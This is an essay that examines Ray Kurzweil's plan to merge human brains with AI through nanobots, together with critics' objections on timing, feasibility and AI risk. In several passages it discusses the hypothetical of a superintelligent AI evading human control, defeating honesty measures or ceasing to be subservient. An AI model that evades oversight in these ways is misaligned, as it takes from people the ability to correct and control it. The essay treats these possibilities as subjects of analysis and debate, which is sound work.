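# Ray Kurzweil's proposal to merge humans with AI, and whether it answers AI risk

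## Kurzweil's plan for connecting the brain to AI

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and author best known for predicting that people will connect their brains to artificial intelligence (AI) and think with both. He was the principal inventor of the first CCD flat-bed scanner and of a machine that reads print aloud to blind people, and he now works at Google as a principal researcher. He laid out the whole forecast in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and updated it in *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI* (2024). In the later book, the Singularity is a point around 2045 when merging with AI will have multiplied human intelligence about a millionfold.

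The merger would join a human brain to AI so closely that the two work as one mind. If advanced AI becomes part of the people it might otherwise compete with, it stops being their rival. Kurzweil writes in *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of the 2024 book, that AI "is not an alien invasion", since it evolves from within human society. He does not offer the merger as a complete safeguard, and his essays of 2014 and 2024 both rank better human governance and institutions as the most important approach to AI safety. Any protection the merger might give also depends on whether and when anyone can build it.

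### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his dates on a claim about the history of technology that he calls the law of accelerating returns. According to *Kurzweil's Law* (2004), an evolutionary process uses the methods it produced at one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress rises exponentially. For example, engineers use one generation of chips to design a better one. Kurzweil argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that people miss this exponential progress because they expect the future to resemble the present.

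The mathematics behind the law is short. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dW/dt = abW.

Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. Kurzweil then adds spending on computers, N, which also rises exponentially as computers become more useful. The growth equation becomes dW/dt = abNW, so the percentage growth rate of W also rises, which he calls double exponential growth.

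The data fit reasonably well for computing. According to Kurzweil's *Scientific American* article *Merging of Mind and Machine*, computer speed per unit cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year after that. In the 2024 summary, a constant dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and buys half a trillion now. This 75-quadrillion-fold rise is about 56 doublings in 85 years, or one every eighteen months on average. That is slower than the yearly doubling Kurzweil usually quotes, though a long average would hide a recent speed-up. The growth continued through changes in technology. Transistors took over when vacuum tubes could shrink no further, and Kurzweil expects a new kind of hardware to replace flat silicon chips in the same way.

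Kurzweil's favourite illustration is the Human Genome Project, which he described to an audience in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*. After seven years the project had collected 1 percent of the genome, and critics extrapolated that the whole genome would take 700 years. Kurzweil reasoned that 1 percent is only seven doublings from 100 percent, and the project finished seven years later.

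Kurzweil told the same audience that the law covers only information technologies. In the questions and answers that accompanied *The Singularity Is Near*, he conceded that nobody can predict a specific project. He compared this to a gas, whose overall behaviour is predictable even though the path of a single molecule is not. A robot that can enter the brain and talk to neurons looks very much like a specific project. To apply the law to it, Kurzweil relies on the further claim that everything of importance, including medicine and manufacturing, will become information technology. There is far less data for that claim than for the computing curve, so the law supports a date for cheap computation much better than a date for a brain link.

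### From the neocortex to the cloud

Kurzweil's plan starts from a theory of the brain. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he described the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles language, planning and abstract thought, as roughly 300 million copies of one general-purpose circuit. Each circuit recognises a pattern and passes its result up a hierarchy. When someone reads, the lowest circuits respond to the strokes of a letter, higher ones to whole letters, and higher ones still to words. Signals also run down the hierarchy, so if a smudge hides one letter, the word-level circuit, which has received signals for the other letters, makes the circuit for the missing letter more likely to respond.

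Kurzweil holds that the same pattern-recognizing machinery does nearly all human thinking, and critics disputed this. The philosopher Colin McGinn argued that pattern recognition belongs to perception and has little to do with emotion, imagination or intention. The psychologist Gary Marcus wanted to see a working computer model, and pointed out that machines programmed along similar lines had often performed poorly.

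The theory matters because it presents the merger as a continuation of the neocortex's earlier expansion. Kurzweil told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that human ancestors grew large foreheads about two million years ago and put the additional neocortex at the top of the hierarchy, which made language, music and science possible. The next addition would be simulated neocortex in the cloud, running on computers in distant data centres.

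The link would use nanobots, hypothetical robots small enough to travel through the brain's capillaries. In Kurzweil's 2024 version, they are electronic devices the size of red blood cells that would enter the brain through the bloodstream, without surgery. They would connect the upper layer of the brain wirelessly to digital neurons in the cloud, much as a phone connects to a remote server. The skull would then no longer limit the size of the neocortex. In his 2005 book, the nonbiological part of the mind, meaning the share of thinking that runs on computers, at least doubles in capacity every year while the biological part stays fixed. At that rate, a nonbiological part that began at 1 percent of the brain's capacity would overtake it in seven years.

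Developments in AI since 2012 have made this plan more awkward. In 2012, Kurzweil expected little from neural networks and preferred other techniques, such as hidden Markov models, which infer a hidden sequence of causes behind a signal like speech. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and nobody designed their layers to match those of the cortex. A brain link would have to translate between two unlike systems, which is probably harder than adding a new layer to a familiar hierarchy.

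### The timetable in 2005 and in 2024

| Milestone | 2005 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI at human level | End of the 2020s | 2029, if not sooner |
| Nanobots | Nanotechnology mature in the 2020s | In the brain in the late 2030s |
| Thinking mostly nonbiological | In the 2030s | Late 2030s at the earliest, given the date of the link |
| Singularity | 2045, with machine intelligence a billion times that of all humans in 2005 | 2045, with human intelligence expanded a millionfold |

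Kurzweil's date for human-level AI has barely moved in a quarter of a century. His 1989 book put it between the early 2020s and the late 2030s, and he settled on 2029 in 1999. Expert opinion then moved towards his date. By his account, AI researchers who met at Stanford to discuss the prediction expected to wait hundreds of years. The consensus was fifty years at a Dartmouth conference in 2006, and twenty to thirty at a later conference in Asilomar, California.

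In 2005, Kurzweil expected human-level AI to come from reverse-engineering the brain, with effective models of every brain region by the mid-2020s and nanobots scanning the brain from inside. Instead, the language models that put human-level AI by 2029 within reach came from training neural networks on enormous amounts of text, and they owe little to brain scans. His AI forecast is roughly on schedule, but the neuroscience that a merger also needs is late.

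Kurzweil's use of "Singularity" has also shifted. In the 2005 questions and answers, he said the merger was "just the precursor" to the Singularity, which would come when machine intelligence redesigned itself too fast for unenhanced humans to follow. In 2024 he uses the word for the expansion of people's own minds. This may be a change of emphasis more than of doctrine, since the 2005 book also has the Singularity begin with the merger. Still, the two numbers in the last row of the table measure different things, so the fall from a billion to a million does not show that he scaled back his prediction.

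The millionfold increase would take twenty doublings. If the link came in 2038, for example, there would be time for only seven yearly doublings before the Singularity in 2045, a factor of 128. The rest would have to come from faster growth, which the law predicts, or from the amount of computing a person could connect to on the first day.

The gap between the first two rows of the timetable matters most for AI risk. Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and far surpass it immediately, but he doesn't expect the first brain links until the late 2030s. For most of a decade, the most capable minds in the world would therefore be machines that nobody had merged with. Human institutions would have to protect people during those years, because the merger couldn't.

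### What the hardware would have to do

The most detailed engineering study of such a link is *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* (Martins, Angelica and colleagues, 2019), which opens with a quotation from Kurzweil. The team is sympathetic to him. Amara Angelica, of Kurzweil Technologies, led the research for *The Singularity Is Near*, and Robert Freitas, another of the twelve authors, reviewed that book's material on nanotechnology. Their design goes further than placing robots in capillaries. The robots would cross the blood–brain barrier (the tightly sealed vessel walls that keep most substances out of the brain) and settle inside individual cells.

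The plan calls for three kinds of robot in the brain. An endoneurobot, about 10 cubic micrometres in volume, would sit in each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, at the point where the outgoing signal usually starts. A synaptobot, of half a cubic micrometre, would monitor each synapse, the junction where one neuron passes signals to another. The brain has about 242 trillion synapses, or some 2,800 per neuron. Gliabots would sit in the glial cells, which support the neurons and are about as numerous, and would help to relay data. The synaptobots could not reach the synapses on their own, so about a trillion transport robots would carry them in, 24 at a time, making roughly ten round trips each.

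Multiplying the number of synaptobots by the volume of each gives a total of about 120 cubic centimetres, and the optical-fibre network that collects their data would add another 30. Together they would take up around a tenth of the volume of the brain's cells, and the skull has no space to spare. Connecting only the neocortex, as Kurzweil proposes, would help less than its share of neurons suggests. It contains about a fifth of the brain's neurons but, on the figures that Martins and colleagues use, about 164 trillion of its synapses, or two thirds.

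Another problem is bandwidth, the amount of information per second that can pass between the brain and a computer. Martins and colleagues start from 4.31 × 10¹⁵ signals per second across all synapses and calculate a data rate of 5.52 × 10¹⁶ bits per second. They cite a transatlantic cable that can carry 160 terabits per second, and one brain at full rate would fill about 345 of these. They call the connection to cloud supercomputers the ultimate bottleneck and propose sending only the data relevant to a given use. Their figure is also very uncertain, since the published estimates they survey for the brain's electrical data rate range from about 10¹¹ to 10²⁹ bits per second.

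Nearly all of this is still theoretical. No one has built any of the three robots, the transport fleet or the fibre network. According to the captions, the article's pictures do not show actual designs, and the "nanofactory" that would make the robots out of diamond-like material is itself a research goal. The technology that existed in 2019 was more limited. Researchers had injected a flexible electronic mesh into living brain tissue through a needle and could use it to monitor and stimulate individual neurons for eight months or more. Another group had linked three people, using electrodes on the scalp and magnetic pulses, so that two of them could tell the third whether to rotate a block in a game like Tetris. The message was a single yes or no, and it got through correctly about 81 percent of the time.

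Martins and colleagues thought it "conceivable" that the full system could arrive within 20 to 30 years, between 2039 and 2049. Although these engineers are sympathetic to the idea, only the early end of their range is close to the time when Kurzweil expects nanobots to be working in people's brains.

### Subsense and the passive particle

The nearest real project is much smaller. Subsense, a company in Palo Alto, California, is developing a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both. In September 2026 it announced that Kurzweil had joined as a product and vision adviser. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, described a plan in which a person would inhale nanoparticles, much like a nasal spray for allergies, and a cap containing magnetic coils would then control them inside the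 brain. The advantage is that, unlike Neuralink's implants, this would not require surgeons to open the skull. The cap displayed at the announcement was a non-working mock-up.

Neurotech Reports' *Subsense Looks to Nanoparticles as Unique BCI Approach* (2025) describes stimulating particles less than 100 nanometres across. Each has a magnetostrictive core, which changes shape in a magnetic field, and a piezoelectric shell, which produces a voltage under mechanical stress. When the coils apply a magnetic field, the core strains the shell, which creates a small electric field that can set off a nearby neuron. MedCity News (2025) likens such particles to antennae. Reading the brain requires a second type of particle, which scatters light differently when the electric field around it changes, and a helmet that detects the scattered light.

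A synaptobot, in the 2019 design, would carry its own computer and sensors, propel itself along a nerve fibre and report from a known synapse. A Subsense particle is about a thousand times smaller in volume and has no computer, motor or transmitter. It responds to whatever field reaches it in the same way as its neighbours do. The cap and its software do all the computing, so precision depends on where the particles lodge and how finely the coils can shape the field. That might well be enough to treat Parkinson's disease, one of the company's first targets, but it falls far short of a separate channel to every synapse, or even to every neuron.

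The underlying science is also young. According to MedCity News, most academic work on nanoparticles in the brain over the past fifteen years has dealt with stimulation, so reading brain signals is less explored. Several groups have used magnetoelectric particles to activate neurons in cell cultures and in rodents, but Nanowerk (2026) reports that results varied unpredictably, with one batch making neurons fire and a nearly identical batch barely affecting them. Zhang, Shotbolt and colleagues (2026), in *Magnetoelectric Nanoparticle-Based Wireless Brain-Computer Interface*, have since worked on the missing physics, apparently independently of Subsense.

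Subsense has raised $27 million, but the total is weak evidence of what outside investors think, because Golden Falcon Capital, the firm of co-founder Artem Sokolov, led the first $17 million and supplied the other $10 million (Ross Law, *Subsense secures $10m to advance BCI R&D efforts*, 2025). The first animal work began in November 2025, according to Webb (2025) in *Subsense Launches Animal Studies To Test Nonsurgical Nanoparticle Brain-Computer Interface*. Subsense (2026) still called itself preclinical when Kurzweil joined, meaning it had not begun trials in people. Later that month the chief executive, Tetiana Aleksandrova, told Chowdhry (2026), in the interview *Subsense*, that the company had grown from nine people to almost forty in a year, was working with live mice and was moving towards larger animals. As of early December 2026, Subsense does not appear to have published any results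 from the mice.

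## What Kurzweil says about the danger from AI

Kurzweil agrees with many of his critics that AI could end human civilisation. He has argued since 2005 that no technical barrier could contain an AI more intelligent than its makers, so his optimism depends much more on human values and institutions than on engineering. He came to this view after a public dispute with Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, over whether to give up dangerous research altogether.

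### The exchange with Bill Joy

Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he heard Kurzweil say in a hotel bar that people would become robots or fuse with them. Kurzweil gave him part of his then-unpublished book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Joy felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might produce things that copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He added that nuclear weapons took rare materials and protected information to build, while the new technologies might let anyone with the right knowledge cause mass destruction.

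Joy rejected the idea of building defensive shields because he thought they would come too late and be at least as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. He did not see merging as a solution either. If people downloaded themselves into machines, he thought, the result would probably not be human in any sense we understand. He proposed relinquishment, which means giving up research on a technology because it is too dangerous. His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, though he admitted that checking compliance would be much harder with commercial technologies.

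Joy quoted Kurzweil as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which, taken literally, allows a chance of disaster of almost one half. In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that he shared Joy's concerns and often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. Their disagreement was about how much research to give up.

Kurzweil opposes broad bans. He argues that giving up a whole field would mean telling people with cancer that work on new treatments had stopped because somebody might misuse it. A ban would also push the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. In the 2005 book he added that the responsible scientists who might have developed defences would no longer have the tools.

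Kurzweil accepted what he called fine-grained relinquishment. Nanotechnologists could agree not to build machines that replicate in the natural environment. They could also use a design called the broadcast architecture, in which a machine cannot copy itself without codes from a secure central server. Regulators, police surveillance and defensive research would provide further protection. He cited computer viruses as evidence that this could work. Antivirus defences had developed alongside the threat, and he put the damage from viruses at less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit of computers and networks.

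The argument that a ban would drive work underground is weaker for AI than for biology. Training the most capable AI systems currently takes enormous data centres, so it is more like nuclear weapons, as Joy describes them, than engineered viruses. A ban would therefore be easier to police than Kurzweil implies, although that may not last if computing keeps getting cheaper as he predicts. Kurzweil also barely addressed the problem of AI in his reply to Joy. He asked who could guarantee that robots more intelligent than people would stay friendly, but none of the protections he listed would guarantee it.

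### The argument that AI "will be us"

Kurzweil took up that question in the 2005 book and set out his answer more compactly in a talk published a year later by a journal of the transhumanist organisation Terasem (Kurzweil 2006). He starts from the rule that a defence has to be more intelligent than the threat. Nanobots could protect people from engineered viruses, and strong AI, his term for AI at or above human level across all kinds of thinking, could protect them from nanobots. But strong AI could also improve its own design, perhaps very rapidly, and people would have nothing more intelligent to protect them from it. If such a system were bent on destroying them, Kurzweil said, they could not do much about it.

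In the 2005 book, Kurzweil concludes that no purely technical strategy will work against dangerous AI, because a greater intelligence will always get round the measures of a lesser one. The replication codes that might restrain a nanobot, for example, work only if the nanobot is not intelligent enough to get round them.

Having given up on containment, Kurzweil argues that AI is emerging from within human civilisation and will in time run inside human bodies and brains, through the nanobot link. People and machines will then form one civilisation, and AI, he writes in the book, "will reflect our values because it will be us". He therefore thinks the best protection is to improve the values that AI will take on. In the talk he lists openness, the free exchange of information and a democratic society, and in the book he includes tolerance and respect for knowledge and diversity.

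Kurzweil told the Terasem audience that the answer was not foolproof but was the best anyone could do, and in the book he concedes that his advice is vague.

Some steps of this argument have much better support than others. Kurzweil bases the claim that the greater intelligence wins on history, in which civilisations with more sophisticated technology have generally prevailed. But those conflicts were between groups whose aims were already opposed, so they provide little evidence about whether people can shape an AI's aims while they are still building it. Hibbard (2005) raised that possibility in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, within weeks of the book's publication.

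AI is plainly emerging from human civilisation, but AI systems pick up bad traits as well as good ones from the people they learn from. Kurzweil himself gave the example of racial and gender bias when Thompson interviewed him before an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations (*Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders, and artificial intelligence ethics*, 2017). He thought researchers could train much of this bias out and might end up with machines less biased than the people they learned from. If so, the improvement would come from deliberate technical work on the AI, not just from its origins in human civilisation.

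Kurzweil mostly assumes that a common origin will give humans and AI common values. Part of the problem is his use of "us", since the 2005 book counts any nonbiological intelligence derived from human civilisation as still human. By that definition, an AI that wiped out every biological person would also be "us", so the definition cannot reassure anybody. The argument needs AI to be part of people in a stronger sense, with their wishes directing what it does. The merger is supposed to achieve this, but it is a forecast for the late 2030s, and the argument still has to show that a person's wishes would direct the AI afterwards.

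Kurzweil writes in the book that the merged era of biological and nonbiological intelligence will eventually give way to a "postbiological" one, in which "it is to be hoped" that human values remain influential. On this account, the merger gives people time to pass on their values but does not guarantee what comes afterwards.

He also recognised that the link would create dangers of its own. Whoever controlled the nanobots in a person's brain could monitor, influence or even control that person's thoughts, and hackers might take over nanobots that someone else had installed. He expected that governments would sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor the software running in people's brains, and he thought the potential for abuse was obvious.

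### Principles, bans and the 2023 pause letter

In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk warned that AI might threaten human survival. Kurzweil replied in *TIME* with an essay, *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*. He pointed out that a billion or more people already had AI, whereas in films one or two groups fight to control it. He considered better governance the most important safeguard. He was more worried than the title suggests. When Fortune (2017) asked him about Musk's warnings, he called biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI "potentially existential risks". He disagreed with Musk about how likely a catastrophe was and how to prevent it.

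Earlier in 2017, Kurzweil attended a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, California. It produced the 23 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), and GeekWire lists him among the signers. The signers agreed that designers should be able to assure that highly autonomous systems share human values, and that people should choose whether to delegate decisions to AI. They also called for "strict safety and control measures" on any AI that can rapidly improve itself.

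That last demand is hard to reconcile with the 2005 book, in which Kurzweil called intelligence inherently impossible to control. He had not changed his mind when he signed the principles, since he told Thompson later that year that intelligence is "inherently uncontrollable" and that no subroutine would keep an AI benign. He also called many of the principles somewhat vague. He probably signed them as good rules for the people who build AI, without believing they could constrain the AI itself.

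His hopes for such rules come from an earlier conference at Asilomar. In 1975, biologists met there to agree on safety guidelines for gene splicing, and Kurzweil told Thompson that abuse of biotechnology had harmed nobody since. He recommended guiding AI in the same way and rejected calls to ban it or slow it down. The precedent doesn't fit that advice very well, because by Kurzweil's own account in the 2005 book, the biologists agreed on their guidelines after a ten-month moratorium. He also accepted in the book that well-defined, narrowly targeted temporary moratoriums might occasionally be necessary.

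In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Kurzweil (2023) explained in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* why he had not signed. He thought "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague to be practical. He also argued that laboratories or countries that agreed to pause might fall far behind those that refused, and that a pause would delay valuable work in medicine, education and renewable energy. He believed a more tailored approach could address the signers' safety concerns, but he did not describe one.

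The complaint about vagueness is fair, because the phrase gave laboratories no measurement to apply. His point about lost benefits is less convincing. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the organisers wanted to stop only the training of models larger than GPT-4. Other AI research and the use of systems already on the market could continue, including in medicine. The coordination problem is more serious, but it also affects any tailored safety rule that takes time or money, since a laboratory that follows the rule can fall behind one that ignores it. A pause would also have held back Kurzweil's employer, Google, among other companies.

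### What changed in the 2024 essay

Kurzweil's fullest recent treatment of the danger is *The Promise and Peril of AI* (Kurzweil, 2024), an essay adapted from his newer book. It begins with an American declaration that urges countries to keep ultimate human control over nuclear weapons. If people authorised an AI to stop an incoming nuclear attack, they would have to decide how much freedom to give it. Any AI general enough to succeed could also carry out an attack.

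He then argues that the merger will make "human control" harder to define. He asks where human decision-making will be once most of people's thinking is nonbiological, but doesn't answer. He calls the distinction between humans and AI "unstable" and recommends working instead on making AI systems safe and aligned with humanity's wellbeing. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour fit what people intend and value.

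In 2005, Kurzweil treated the disappearing line between people and machines as a reason to trust AI, but in 2024 he treats it as a reason not to rely on human control. For example, a rule that a human must approve every missile launch would mean much less if that human's judgement ran mostly on remote computers. If people are going to do most of their thinking with AI, the AI needs to be safe before they connect to it, so the merger can't be what makes it safe.

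He also rewrote the central sentence of his 2005 argument, which said that AI would be us because it would be embedded in our bodies and brains. The essay instead says that AI will reflect our values because it is emerging from "a deeply integrated economic infrastructure", and it calls AI us only "in an important sense". This version applies now, before nanobots exist, but it is a weaker claim, since a company's products can be part of the economy without reflecting the values of the people who use them. As in 2005, Kurzweil relies on the market, arguing that people build AI to solve human problems and that each step has to win buyers. He now introduces this as "one hopeful argument".

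His view of technical safety work has changed more. In 2005 he discussed proposals for "friendly AI" and thought it infeasible to devise a strategy that would ensure success. In 2024 he calls eliciting latent knowledge a promising line of alignment research. It aims to get an AI to report everything relevant that it knows, even when the people asking would prefer to hear something else. Kurzweil explains the need for it with the game of Go. If a program far stronger than any human explained its moves, even the best player in the world would not entirely grasp the explanation. He argues that people will likewise be unable to understand most decisions made by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Honest answers to particular questions would still be useful to them.

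Kurzweil does not reconcile this with his older claim that a greater intelligence will always get around a lesser one's measures. If that claim is right, a superintelligence could also defeat a method for making it honest. The two views are compatible only if researchers can make an AI honest while it is still weak enough to check, and it stays honest as it becomes more intelligent.

Kurzweil has also become friendlier to regulation. In 2005 he praised the computer industry for thriving with almost none. In 2024 he welcomes the European Union's AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries pledged to prioritise safe AI development. He expects early rules to contain mistakes and thinks the key question is how quickly policymakers can learn. He also worries more openly about competition, since military powers have strong reasons to race for superintelligence and may neglect alignment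 as they do. He still considers it very difficult to usefully restrict any fundamental AI capability, and he doubts that a country would want to observe a ban on autonomous weapons if its enemies ignored it.

Kurzweil still puts governance and institutions first. His evidence is that violence has fallen over recent centuries and that the world has avoided the nuclear war most people around him expected when he was growing up. He also wants the powers of AI to be "broadly distributed", so that its effects reflect the values of humanity as a whole, because merging with AI will enhance people's intelligence "regardless of our values". He therefore accepts that a merger would make a cruel or reckless person more capable without making them morally better.

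Kurzweil's nuclear example fits awkwardly with his aim of putting AI in as many hands as possible, because governments have kept nuclear weapons in few hands. He may be right that wide access would prevent one company or state from dominating others. But it would also give dangerous abilities to more people who want to do harm, so his approach depends on defence staying ahead of attack, as he thinks it has with computer viruses.

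Reviewers of the book thought he took the dangers too lightly. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) counts about 20 pages on the perils, including misaligned AI, and objects that he dismisses them as unlikely. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* finds little suspicion in the book of what governments and companies might do with such technology. For example, Kurzweil was disappointed that Meta had stopped work on a device for translating brain waves into words, and the reviewer saw no sign that he worried about a company reading people's thoughts. This criticism is more damaging than Nautilus', because Kurzweil puts governance first and relies on governments and companies.

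Kurzweil was still basing his argument on AI's human origins in November 2026. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he said that people had put language and purpose into a machine, that it "did not come from Mars", and that it was a way of expanding who we are. He did not explain in that short remark why something people made should go on sharing their values.

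## Would a merged mind be safe? Critics and replies

The merger is supposed to let a person's wishes direct the AI that becomes part of their mind. Critics doubt that it would, arguing that the merger would come too late, that the biological part of the mind would soon be too small to matter, that human values are themselves dangerous, and that the person might not survive the process. Kurzweil's writings contain replies to most of these objections, although he does not claim that the merger would keep people safe without good governance.

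### The years before the link

On Kurzweil's timetable, the first brain links come most of a decade after human-level AI, so the merger cannot protect anyone in between. The order would probably stay the same even if the dates moved. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, survey proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly what Kurzweil calls strong AI. They cite the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's analogy that working out the principles of flight and building a Boeing 747 is much easier than enlarging a living bird until it can carry passengers, while keeping it healthy. Yudkowsky was writing about uploading, which means copying a whole mind onto a computer. The analogy fits a brain link even better, since the brain has to keep working throughout.

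Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, thought that both the AI and the brain science would arrive later than Kurzweil predicted. He and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. According to AI Impacts' summary of the argument, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, human-level AI requires software as well as fast hardware. Researchers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen expected none of these approaches to succeed by 2045.

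His main reason was what he called the complexity brake. The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. In the passage Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, Allen and Greaves add that evolution has shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job, unlike the billions of identical transistors in a computer. Duplicating the brain would not avoid the problem. In an example reported in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they say that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate flight without knowledge of how the parts work together.

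Kurzweil replied within days. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), he complained that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book and had cited only a 2001 essay. He had already answered the point about complexity ten years earlier, in *Response to Stephen Hawking* (2001). There he put the human genome at 800 million bytes, or about 23 million without repetitions, which was smaller than Microsoft Word. On his account, the genome specifies partly random wiring and the brain then organises itself as it learns, so the underlying design is far simpler than the finished organ.

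That may be a good reason to think scientists can discover the brain's general principles. But a link would have to work with the finished organ, which differs from person to person and is, by Kurzweil's own estimate, millions of times more complex than the genome. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, considers the possibility that a full causal account of behaviour would require recording a large fraction of the brain's neurons while stimulating another large set. In that case, scientists might need something like Kurzweil's nanobots to learn how to use them.

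A better reply, from Cannon (2011) in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, is that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. A neural network might learn to translate between a brain and a computer without anybody having a theory of either. It would still need to learn from recordings of very large numbers of neurons, which nobody can collect yet.

Allen's pessimism about building AI from scratch now looks mistaken. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach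 up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers.

AI is also speeding up research on AI. METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026, as reported in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). The estimate is rough, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

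The models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Human-level AI across all kinds of thinking could therefore take longer than the software results suggest, but Kurzweil's date of 2029 is now easy to take seriously.

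Allen was wrong that AI would have to wait for neuroscience, but his mistake makes the timing problem worse for Kurzweil, because the link between brains and AI still has to wait for it. A very capable AI might speed up the neuroscience and perhaps design the link years ahead of schedule, although animal studies and human trials take time that faster thinking cannot remove. People would also have to trust that AI to design something that goes inside their heads.

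Kurzweil's other reply is that people and machines already form one civilisation. In the 2001 response, he wrote that AI was "the human-technology civilization taking the next step in evolution". In *So what is the singularity?* (2005), he added that modern civilisation would halt without its intelligent software. People do depend on machines, but that does not mean they control them. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that as AI systems make more of the decisions, they will become harder to replace, even if they stop being subservient. A hospital that cannot run without its software is more exposed to a fault in that software. Until the link exists, Kurzweil has to rely on better governance and institutions, the safeguard he already ranks first.

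### The shrinking biological part

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis argued in a 2005 book, which Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise, that merging would be pointless even if the link arrived early enough. A computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological part of the hybrid would be insignificant, and the resulting mind would hardly differ from a pure AI.

If the nonbiological part starts equal to the brain and doubles every year while the brain stays the same, after n years the brain's share of the total is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ).

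| Years after the link | Nonbiological capacity (brain = 1) | Brain's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 32 | 3% |
| 7 | 128 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 0.0001% |

The last row corresponds to the millionfold expansion Kurzweil expects by 2045, when the brain would supply about one millionth of a person's thinking capacity.

Kurzweil accepts these numbers. Sotala and Yampolskiy write that he makes the same argument as de Garis, citing Kurzweil's 2001 response to Hawking. Hawking had recommended genetic engineering, which Kurzweil dismissed as far too slow, and connecting brains to computers so that artificial brains would contribute to human intelligence "rather than opposing it". Kurzweil agreed about the connection but warned that it would let humans keep pace with AI for only "a couple of additional decades", until around the middle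 of the century. He credited the roboticist Hans Moravec with observing that a hybrid brain would end up 99.999…% nonbiological, and concluded that the biological portion "becomes pretty trivial".

The survey slightly overstates the agreement between de Garis and Kurzweil, because de Garis thinks the numbers make merging pointless and Kurzweil does not. Kurzweil adds that the nonbiological intelligence derives from human intelligence anyway. This is an early version of his argument that AI will be us, and it has the same weakness.

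A better reply to de Garis is that the brain could do a small share of the computing and still be in control. A ship's captain is a tiny fraction of the ship's weight, yet decides where it goes. But the captain understands the ship reasonably well, whereas after ten years of doubling the brain would be trying to direct a system with a thousand times its own capacity. Kurzweil's rule that a greater intelligence will always get round the measures of a lesser one ought to apply here too, which implies that the brain could not restrain a nonbiological part that had aims of its own.

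The outcome therefore depends on whether the nonbiological part has different aims, which Sotala and Yampolskiy think is a matter of how engineers build it. An extension that used the brain's basic architecture and integrated with it gradually might leave a person roughly human-like, with their original values. Connecting the brain to programs that work very differently could substantially change how the brain works. Even smaller differences might lead people to adopt what the engineer Kevin Warwick calls "cyborg values".

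Kurzweil's digital neocortex sounds like a brain-like extension, but the leading AI systems of 2026 are not built that way. People would have to choose a brain-like design deliberately and keep choosing it when other designs worked better. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect close copies of the human mind to lose out to less human, more efficient designs. They also report the philosopher Nick Bostrom's speculation that people might hand over so many of their skills to external modules that they stopped experiencing anything, and that they would outcompete those who refused.

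### Whose values the merged mind would have

Even if the human part stayed in charge, a merged mind would be only as safe as the human. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard raised this objection in a May 2006 email to Kurzweil, *two questions for Ray Kurzweil* (Hibbard, 2006). He quoted the line that AI will reflect our values because it will be us, and pointed out that the values of some humans have caused much misery for others. He asked whether people who became radically more intelligent than the rest, but kept all their competitive instincts, could create a society that the vast majority would not want.

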